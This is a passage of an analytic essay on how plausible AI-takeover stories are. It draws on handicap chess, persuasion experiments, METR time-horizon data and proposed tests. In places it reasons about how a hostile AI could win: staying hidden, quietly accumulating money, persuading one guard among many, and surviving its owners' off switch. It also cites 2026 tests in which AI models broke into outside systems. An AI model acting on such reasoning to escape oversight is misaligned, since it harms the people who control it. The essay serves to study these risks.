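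The plot depends on how many rounds of making and testing the machine needs. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans need no repeat rounds because the first vials work. If the machine needed ten rounds and each took two weeks to order, make, test and report, the job would take about five months, however fast the designer could think. A mind with better models of chemistry would need fewer rounds, but nobody has measured how many fewer. An AI in a hurry might do better to use existing factories, money and weapons instead of a new machine, but those belong to other people.

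## How much cleverness counts against opponents with more resources

In the stories, a clever side that owns almost nothing beats a less clever side that owns the factories, the money and the off switch. How believable that is depends on how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. People can rarely measure either the skill or the disadvantage outside games, but in chess, ratings measure the players' skill, and the stronger player can be given a known disadvantage by starting with a piece missing.

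### Giving away a rook

In chess, every 400 points of rating advantage multiply a player's expected odds by ten. A player who leads by 400 points should therefore score 91% of the available points, counting a draw as half a point, and one who leads by 200 should score 76%.

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, has versions that specialise in playing with pieces missing. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes 31 games in which the program started without a rook. Its human opponents each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while the program played at blitz speed, which allows each side only a few minutes. The program won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, which is strong club level, and a player with all the pieces would need a rating of about 2321 to match its score against them.

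Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these versions, estimates that in slow chess an international master rated about 2400 would break even against the program if it started without a rook. He estimates that a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even if it started without a knight, so at that level a knight roughly offsets the program's greater skill. If ratings predict handicap games as well as they predict ordinary ones, a player rated 2800, about the level of the world's best, would score 91% against the program with an extra rook and 76% with an extra knight.

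Cleverness is worth more when the humans have to hurry. In blitz games against some of the world's top 50 players, the version of the program that starts without one of its rooks won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. Each player gets about five minutes for a 60-move game in that format and two hours in the Jerusalem one. Giving the humans 24 times as long therefore seems to lower the program's performance rating by nearly 600 points, though the opponents were also different. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players alive, lost one match 14 to 2 with an extra knight and another 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

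The latest test, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), was harsher. The program gave up its queen in return for one knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games. The program scored over 86% in the first 300 games against masters and grandmasters, most of which allowed three minutes a side. Kaufman then added a second per move, and after several more days Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. Nobody else reached an even score. Kaufman is sure the program's results would get worse with every extra minute.

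These versions are still improving. An earlier Leela Chess Zero post, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, put the program at about 2250 on the Lichess website when it gave a queen for a knight. Kaufman now puts it at about 2800 there. The older figure is for somewhat slower games, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

If both sides played perfectly, the side with the extra rook would win, so even a perfect program would have to wait for its opponent to make mistakes. Matthew Sadler, another grandmaster, says that finding the best move matters much less in these games than keeping the position tense, and that the program often has to accept an even worse position to have a chance of winning. In Jerusalem, no human won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some lost with 90 to 92%. An opponent with more resources can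 make some mistakes against a superhuman player and still win, but surprisingly few.

Go has long had a handicap system in which the weaker player starts with two to nine extra stones on the board. Professionals used to guess that they would need three or four against a perfect opponent. In January 2018 a program from the Chinese company Tencent gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 games out of 15 by exploiting a blind spot that researchers had found with another program. As with OpenAI Five, a program that beats the best humans in ordinary play can still lose to much weaker ones. But Pelrine's opponent had been available for anyone to study, and people facing a hostile AI would have to find its weakness before they lost.

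### When more skill stops helping

In noughts and crosses, two players who know the basics always draw, so a superintelligence would draw every game against a careful ten-year-old. If the child could start with two crosses instead of one, the superintelligence would lose every game. The child takes the centre and a corner, the superintelligence has to block the diagonal, and the child takes another corner and threatens two lines at once. Chess is different because nobody can work through all the continuations, so even grandmasters make mistakes that a better player can exploit.

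Hidden information can also make skill useless. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will win, lose and draw equally often against any opponent. People who choose for themselves fall into patterns that a cleverer player can exploit. Overseers who timed their inspections randomly would get some of the same protection. But hidden information often helps the clever side. In *That Alien Message*, the aliens don't know they have an opponent, whereas the chess program's opponents know they are playing and can see all its pieces.

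Luck matters less the more rounds there are. Suppose two players bet one chip a round until one of them has everything. The cleverer player starts with a chips, the richer one with b, and the cleverer one wins each round with probability p. Writing r for (1 − p)/p, the cleverer player's chance of taking everything is

(1 − rᵃ) / (1 − rᵃ⁺ᵇ),

as long as p is not exactly one half.

| Chance of winning each round | 1 chip against 99 | 10 chips against 990 |
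|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 51% | 4% | 33% |
| 55% | 18% | 87% |
| 60% | 33% | 98% |

A player with a small advantage in each round can thus beat an opponent with 99 times as much money, but only if they survive the early rounds and the opponent keeps accepting small bets. An AI that quietly earned money in financial markets might be like the player with ten chips. An AI that its owners would switch off after one visible failure is like a player with one chip, who will probably go broke even with a 60% chance of winning each round.

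### Persuasion, measured

Most of the plots also need the AI to talk people into things. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. On average across conditions, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive feature they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

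Larger models did slightly better. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, so a thousandfold increase would add just under five. Among models that companies had tuned in their own ways, the trend was too weak to distinguish from zero. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their later training. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average, which counts somewhat against stories in which an AI wins by studying its keepers' psychology.

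Computing power is only a rough guide to ability, so comparing older and newer models is also useful. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested a model from early 2025 on 5,267 people and found it no more persuasive than a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. Several of the same researchers then tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report that conversations with the AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 points on average, against 13.5 for an advertisement. They conclude that rising general ability is making models more persuasive.

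The evidence that persuasiveness rises steadily with each generation of models is limited. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments a few months apart, and Grok 4 was the only model in both. On the minimum wage, it moved 12.7% of people in the first and 10.7% in the second, so differences between the experiments can be as large as differences between generations of models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between three families of models, but it compared only a dozen results.

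Comparisons with skilled humans are more informative. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading models with four kinds of human persuader in 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
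|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters, and no individual persuader did better than the AI's average. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

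So the AI won by supplying more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when it was slowed down, and did not make better use of each message than the best humans. There may be a limit to how much a few hundred words can change a stranger's opinion, and elite debaters may already be near it. Or the models of 2025 and 2026 may have been no better than elite debaters at choosing what to say, in which case a cleverer model could still be more persuasive. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It does suggest that speed helps with persuasion only up to the rate at which a person can read.

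When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In a superintelligence story, the AI has to get people to act, and how much it changes their opinions is a poor guide to whether they will. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in total, in which a conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. In the contest with professional canvassers, the AI persuaded people to give an extra 21p of a £1 bonus to charity, and the canvassers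 an extra 7p. Signing a petition or giving away a few pence is a much smaller step than releasing an AI against an employer's orders.

People seem harder to persuade when they have firm views. In an experiment before the 2024 American election, AI raised support for a presidential candidate by two or three points on a 100-point scale, which is still more than political advertising usually achieves (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The 2,306 participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025, *Artificial intelligence*), so a warning does not fully protect people.

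But an AI may not need to persuade the average person. Suppose only one person in a hundred would agree to a risky request. An AI that could ask 300 people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one who agreed, while an AI that had to persuade one particular guard would have a 1% chance. However, about 297 of the 300 would refuse, and any of them might report it. The humans in *That Alien Message* have to persuade their own keepers, so strength of persuasion matters much more for them than it would for an AI that could write to anyone.

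### Clever people and clever organisations

Intelligence helps humans get money and power, but only modestly. In 2007, the sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined the results of many long-running studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence test scores and later income. At that correlation, someone who scores higher than 84% of people can expect to earn more than about 58%. In 2004, Timothy Judge and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.27 between intelligence and leadership. Swedish military records, which cover more than a million men, show that the typical head of a large company scored in the top 17%, but hardly any of the men who score that high run a large company.

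A reader commenting on the review in The Argument made the same point, saying that many academics are much cleverer than the country's leaders but get almost no advantage from it. Another reader replied that differences in intelligence between humans are small enough for other things to outweigh them, and that the importance of intelligence becomes obvious only when the gap is large. This is Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet, and chess supports it. Nerves, preparation and luck decide many games between grandmasters, but the program is so much better than all of them that it can give away a piece and still win. A correlation of 0.2 comes from people who mostly score within 30 points of the average, so it is weak evidence either way about a mind far outside that range.

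The first reader also doubted that large gaps in intelligence always bring control. A five-year-old cannot trick her parent, but she doesn't have the same control over the family's cats, although she is much cleverer than they are. Humans would gladly be rid of *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria, but are nowhere near eradicating it. These examples show that being cleverer doesn't always get you what you want, since a mosquito survives by breeding quickly in many places and doesn't have to outthink anyone. They offer less reassurance that humans would keep control of the world, because mosquitoes have not stopped people from building cities wherever they liked. Similarly, an AI that took our factories would not need to catch every one of us to be in control.

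Hanson, who doubts that any single project could outgrow everyone else, points to organisations. Firms and states already outthink individuals. A company with thousands of engineers can design an airliner, which no single person could do, yet laws, competitors and customers still constrain it. An AI would differ from a company in important ways, because a company thinks no faster than its staff, who also quarrel, leave and leak secrets. Large companies are also kept in check mainly by other large organisations, such as rival firms, courts and governments. The comparison is therefore reassuring if many AIs of similar ability keep one another in check, but much less so if one AI faces only humans.

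Organisations have sometimes escaped their constraints. The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants, and two centuries later it ruled much of India with an army of about 200,000, most of them Indian soldiers. It borrowed from local bankers, hired local troops and took sides in disputes between rulers, so most of the resources it used belonged to the people it came to rule. The British government took over its territories in 1858. The example shows that a small group can take control of a much larger society, but doing so can take generations, and the Company was backed by a navy and a state.

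During tests in 2026, AI models from several companies got past some outside organisations' defences and entered their computer systems. This is evidence that a program can act on the world against its makers' intentions, and it makes the break-ins in superintelligence stories easier to believe. It is not evidence of superhuman ability, because human intruders often get into companies' systems too, and their success depends on how weak the defences are as well as on their skill. To take over a company's resources, an intruder would also have to keep its access after the owners realised it was there and started looking for it.

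## How the predictions have fared and which tests could decide

Yudkowsky, Hanson, Kelly and Chollet published their main arguments between 2008 and 2017, and events have since tested some of their predictions. A forecast about AI can be wrong about when capable machines will arrive or about what they will be able to do. The dispute over superintelligence stories is about what the machines could do, so a badly wrong date may matter less than it seems.

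| Who and when | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI will probably show "a fast, local increase in capability" | Progress is fast, but several large companies share it |
| Hanson, 2014 | Software may rival human abilities "in centuries" | Far too slow |
| Kelly, 2017 | There is "zero evidence" that machine intelligence grows exponentially | Wrong on at least one measure |
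| Kelly, 2017 | "No one entity will do all we do better" | Still true, by a shrinking margin |
| Chollet, 2017 | Self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice" | Undecided, though AI progress has sped up |
| Chollet, 2017 | All intelligence is specialised | Much too strong as a forecast about AI |

### A measure that doubles

Before writing his essay, Kelly asked many AI experts for evidence of exponential growth. They agreed that nobody had a measure of intelligence and that progress wasn't exponential anyway. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, told him that each new level of AI takes exponentially more computation and complexity to reach. Kelly concluded that only the inputs were growing exponentially, and that AIs were not getting twice as smart "every 3 years, or even every 10 years".

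Eight years later, the research group METR published a measure of AI ability that does double. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that it completes with 50% success. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

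On this measure, then, Kelly's statement became false within a few years of his making it. But a doubling in hours need not be a doubling in intelligence. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. The same data rise exponentially if we count hours and in a straight line if we count doublings, which is close to what Kurzweil told Kelly about levels. Kelly was right that the inputs were growing enormously. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, partly to keep METR's line going up. A rise achieved by increasing spending is not evidence that gains in intelligence produce further gains on their own.

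The measurements are also imprecise for the most capable models. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for one model, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set contained few tasks long enough to test it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete. The November tasks fixed part of this problem, but the 27-hour figure still covers only work whose answers a computer or an examiner can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models' designs had still improved in a year, from clearly below METR's standard to borderline.

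AI's time horizons are much shorter on real jobs than on benchmarks. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave figures 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. But AI is improving on real work too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, double the figure for March.

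### General but uneven

Kelly thought that a mind built to do everything could not match specialised minds at their own tasks, and Chollet denied that general intelligence exists at all. They would hardly have expected one kind of model to prove theorems, write software and win arguments with champion debaters, as general-purpose language models now do. Specialised systems are still better at some tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape (AlphaFold) or playing chess a rook down (Leela). But breadth has reduced performance on individual tasks much less than Kelly and Chollet supposed.

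Some of the unevenness they described remains. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in families of four close variants, and when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

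The test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions on which at least one of five earlier models had failed. It also dates quickly, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes significant progress on it within six months. Still, small failure rates matter a great deal to the stories. If a mind gets each step right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes a 50-step plan only 22% of the time. A real agent can check its work and try again, unless its overseers have noticed the mistake.

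Chollet has changed his timelines more than his principles. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards human-level general AI by five to ten years, because its success drew the whole field into large language models (Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats the remark). In 2025, after models that reason at length before answering had done well on his own puzzles, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had cut his estimate from about ten more years to about five. In spring 2026 his foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports him saying that the top models scored below 1% at that point, and that a rapid rise would be real progress towards general intelligence. It is good for a sceptic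 to commit to a test like this, but the test concerns how soon AI will learn as flexibly as people do. His 2017 argument that bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion could still hold even if a model got a perfect score.

### Several leaders, and perhaps a private one

Nothing like the fast, local increase that Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 has happened so far. The leading companies are large, and their public models are close in ability. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes a ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the ranking at its most expensive setting and ties with its rivals at the next setting down.

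Hanson did better on this point, but the same reasoning led him to get the date wrong. He thought that a capable mind needed thousands of good modules, that people would have to improve them more or less one at a time, and that the choice of overall design made little difference. Modern models do contain a huge amount of detail, as he expected, but they acquire nearly all of it in one process, by training on text that anyone with enough money can collect. So acquiring the detail took years instead of centuries, and several companies did it at about the same time.

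Yudkowsky could reply that he was describing a stage that AI has only just reached. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that scores on Anthropic's ability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. If AI caused all of it, the formula 1/(1 − k) gives a k of about 0.47, where k is the number of further gains that each gain produces. If AI caused just over half, k is about 0.3. Both figures are too low for an explosion but well above what anyone could have claimed for Engelbart's mouse. METR expects AI's contribution to grow.

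METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on experiments and staff.

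The staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that were true of everyone, and the company as a whole went only 1.9 times as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that nearly half of the work had not sped up. The comparison is crude because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the 1.9 is an average over a year in which the models kept improving. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress. But the two numbers are hard to reconcile unless something other than the researchers' output largely determines how fast the company moves.

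Anthropic's staff use models that are ahead of the public ones, and thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is plain only when those models are counted. A tie between public models could therefore hide a private lead. The gap in capability can also widen while the lead in months stays the same. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company three months behind has a time horizon a little over half as long as the leader's. If they doubled every month, the same company's would be an eighth as long. Hanson's record is good so far, but the ties of 2026 are weak evidence about what would happen if progress sped up that much.

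### Failures of timing and failures about power

The failed predictions by Hanson, Kelly and Yudkowsky give us little evidence about how much power greater intelligence brings. Hanson's forecast of "in centuries" was about how hard minds are to build, and it would have been just as wrong if superintelligences turned out to be brilliant but almost powerless. Kelly's claim that growth would not be exponential was about how ability rises with money and effort. Yudkowsky's prediction of a small project was about who would get the ability first.

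The failed prediction about breadth matters more. In the stories, one mind has to do chemistry, break into networks and persuade people, and Kelly and Chollet can no longer rely on the reasons they gave for doubting that such a mind could exist. The mathematical results of 2026 also count against the view that returns to thinking stop near the human level, though Kelly's bottlenecks matter least in mathematics.

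Other evidence supports the critics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists an October study in which AI agents wrote more code without producing more finished software, because people still had to review it. This result is a small-scale failure of thinkism in one of the fields where AI is strongest.

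### Thinking against data

Most of this evidence mixes the effects of better minds with those of more thinking, data and money. An experiment could separate these effects by giving a model a fixed set of measurements from an invented world with hidden laws, like the ones ARIA's Albert explores. The model would think for one hour, then ten, a hundred and a thousand, and after each period it would predict the results of experiments it had not seen.

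The designers of an invented world can calculate the limit on how accurate predictions about it could be. Suppose the archive records a hundred tosses of a roughly fair coin. An estimate of the coin's bias will typically be off by about five percentage points, however long anyone thinks about the tosses, and halving that error takes four hundred tosses. More thought could therefore help a model that is off by twenty points much more than one that is off by six, which is already near the limit.

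The researchers would then keep the thinking time at one hour and supply ten, a hundred and a thousand times as many measurements. Comparing the two sets of results would show how much evidence extra thinking can replace. If a thousand hours of thinking about 100 experiments produce predictions as good as one hour of thinking about 1,000 experiments, a thousandfold increase in thinking has replaced nine experiments in ten.

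Yudkowsky should lower his estimate of the returns to intelligence if the predictions stop improving well short of the calculated limit, more data would still improve them, and each new generation of models stops at about the same place. Kelly and titotal should raise theirs if models come close to the limit using archives with which human scientists fail, or if each generation replaces a larger share of the experiments. Invented laws are short and tidy, which makes them easier to work out by reasoning, so a good result would need to be repeated with real measurements. For instance, a model could be asked to predict the last few years of results in some branch of biology, with those results withheld from it.

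*Humanity's First Exam* includes a small test of this kind, in which researchers let models reason for longer about the same questions. The extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. The pictures contained the answers, so the problem was not a lack of data. A model that misreads a picture probably keeps reasoning from the misreading. More thinking can therefore stop helping because of how a mind takes in evidence, well before it has used all the evidence available.

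### Results in the world, field by field

Another way to measure returns is to plot what people achieve with AI against the ability of the models they use. For drug design, the vertical axis could be the number of rounds of synthesis and testing needed to get a molecule that meets a fixed specification. For software, it could be the number of finished features that customers keep using. If the curve flattens as models improve, extra ability now makes little difference in that field.

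Lewis raises a serious difficulty here, which is that scores that only rank models can't answer questions about returns to scale. If benchmark scores are of this kind, the distance between two models on the horizontal axis is arbitrary. Anyone can then make a rising curve look straight, or seem to level off, by stretching the axis in some places and squeezing it in others.

Comparing fields avoids much of the problem. Suppose that from one model to the next, output in mathematics rises tenfold while the number of synthesis rounds in drug design falls by 10%. Stretching the axis stretches both curves equally, so the contrast remains. A flat curve also stays flat on any scale. OpenAI's agents show a similar contrast within one company. They succeed at 79% of jobs that involve monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models to users.

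Kelly predicts that the curves will flatten early wherever experiments are slow. He should change his mind if laboratory fields follow mathematics a few years later, especially if the number of experiments per discovery keeps falling. Yudkowsky should change his mind if that number stays the same through several generations of much stronger models. Researchers would have to choose the measures before seeing the results. They would also have to keep budgets roughly constant, because otherwise a field that merely received more money would appear to benefit greatly from more intelligence.

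### Contests with unequal resources

Handicap chess measures how far skill can make up for missing pieces, but it doesn't include factories, allies or an off switch. Researchers could run similar contests in simulated companies, markets and computer networks, sealed off from the real ones. One side would have the better AI, while the other would have more money, staff or time, and the power to shut its opponent down. The researchers would increase the second side's advantage until each side won half the games, and repeat the contest with each new generation of models.

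How that break-even advantage changes from one model to the next matters more than its size. If one model breaks even against opponents with three times its resources, the next against ten times and the one after against thirty, Yudkowsky's stories become easier to believe, and Chollet should say so. If three generations in a row break even at about three to one, more skill has stopped making up for a larger disadvantage in resources in that contest, and Yudkowsky should explain why the real world would be different. Some of the defenders should not be told whether they have an opponent, because the aliens in *That Alien Message* don't know they have one, and that ignorance may help the attacker more than any amount of intelligence.

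A variation would test Hanson's view by giving the side with more resources its own AI, three or six months behind its opponent's. Hanson expects many competing projects to keep one another in check, so he should worry if a six-month lead regularly beats ten times the resources. Yudkowsky should worry less about a local explosion if the slightly weaker AI is nearly always enough to protect its owners.

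### Plots written down in advance

Storytellers could make their plots easier to test by publishing each step as a forecast. Someone who finds the vials in *That Alien Message* plausible could predict that an AI of a stated ability will design proteins that assemble into a specified harmless structure, with at least an 80% chance that the first batch works. Laboratories could then test the prediction. The persuasion and the disguised orders could also be turned into separate forecasts and tested with volunteers and harmless goods.

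Suppose Yudkowsky gave the first batch an 80% chance of working and Kelly gave it 10%. If it worked, a reader who had trusted them equally should favor Yudkowsky by eight to one, because he thought success eight times as likely. If it failed, the reader should favor Kelly by 4.5 to one, because he gave failure a 90% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 20%. One trial would not establish who was the better judge, but comparing their probabilities with the results of a dozen steps would.

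Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, has shown how to do this. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. In March she judged that forecast already much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although the harder tasks make the comparison inexact. At least one of her two public judgments was wrong, and readers can check by how much.

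More dramatic forecasts are harder to score. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the intelligence explosion in 2027. If that year passes without one, he will have been wrong. The article also quotes Paul Christiano, who sees "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Six months without either would hardly count against him, because he gave no probability and many readers would take "reasonable" to mean well below half.

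None of this would be expensive by the industry's standards. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and cost over a million dollars, a tiny fraction of what companies spend on chips. The laboratory tests would cost more and take longer, and companies would have to let outsiders publish results that the companies now withhold.

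### A still smarter mind

Every test of this kind uses an existing AI, and a superintelligence would be more capable. If the proteins don't assemble, or the break-even advantage stays at three to one, a defender can say that a smarter designer or player would have done better. That may be true each time, but if defenders can always give this reply, no experiment could count against their claim.

Defenders can avoid this problem by committing to a trend among minds that exist. They might predict that each tenfold increase in a model's time horizon will at least halve the number of synthesis rounds needed for a new molecular machine. If a job takes 32 rounds now, five such increases should bring it down to one. If the number had only fallen to 30 after two increases, defenders would have to give up the trend or at least expect much less from the next three. A fall to eight would be strong evidence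 for them, long before any AI could do the job at the first attempt.

Some defenders would refuse such tests because they expect a threshold. AI might show modest returns for years and then pass a point at which everything changes, as our ancestors did. These defenders can still make the claim testable by naming a sign that would appear before the threshold, such as an AI that invents better training methods unaided, and saying within how many years of that sign the jump must come. If they can't name a sign, their view could still be correct and could be a reason for caution, but no story could make it a finding about intelligence.

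Critics need to make the same kind of commitment, since they can always imagine another bottleneck. If an AI needed only two rounds to design the machine, Kelly could say that the real difficulty was manufacturing it, and then getting people to use it. He should name the step he expects to remain a bottleneck, and say how few attempts or months would lead him to admit that thinking had replaced it.
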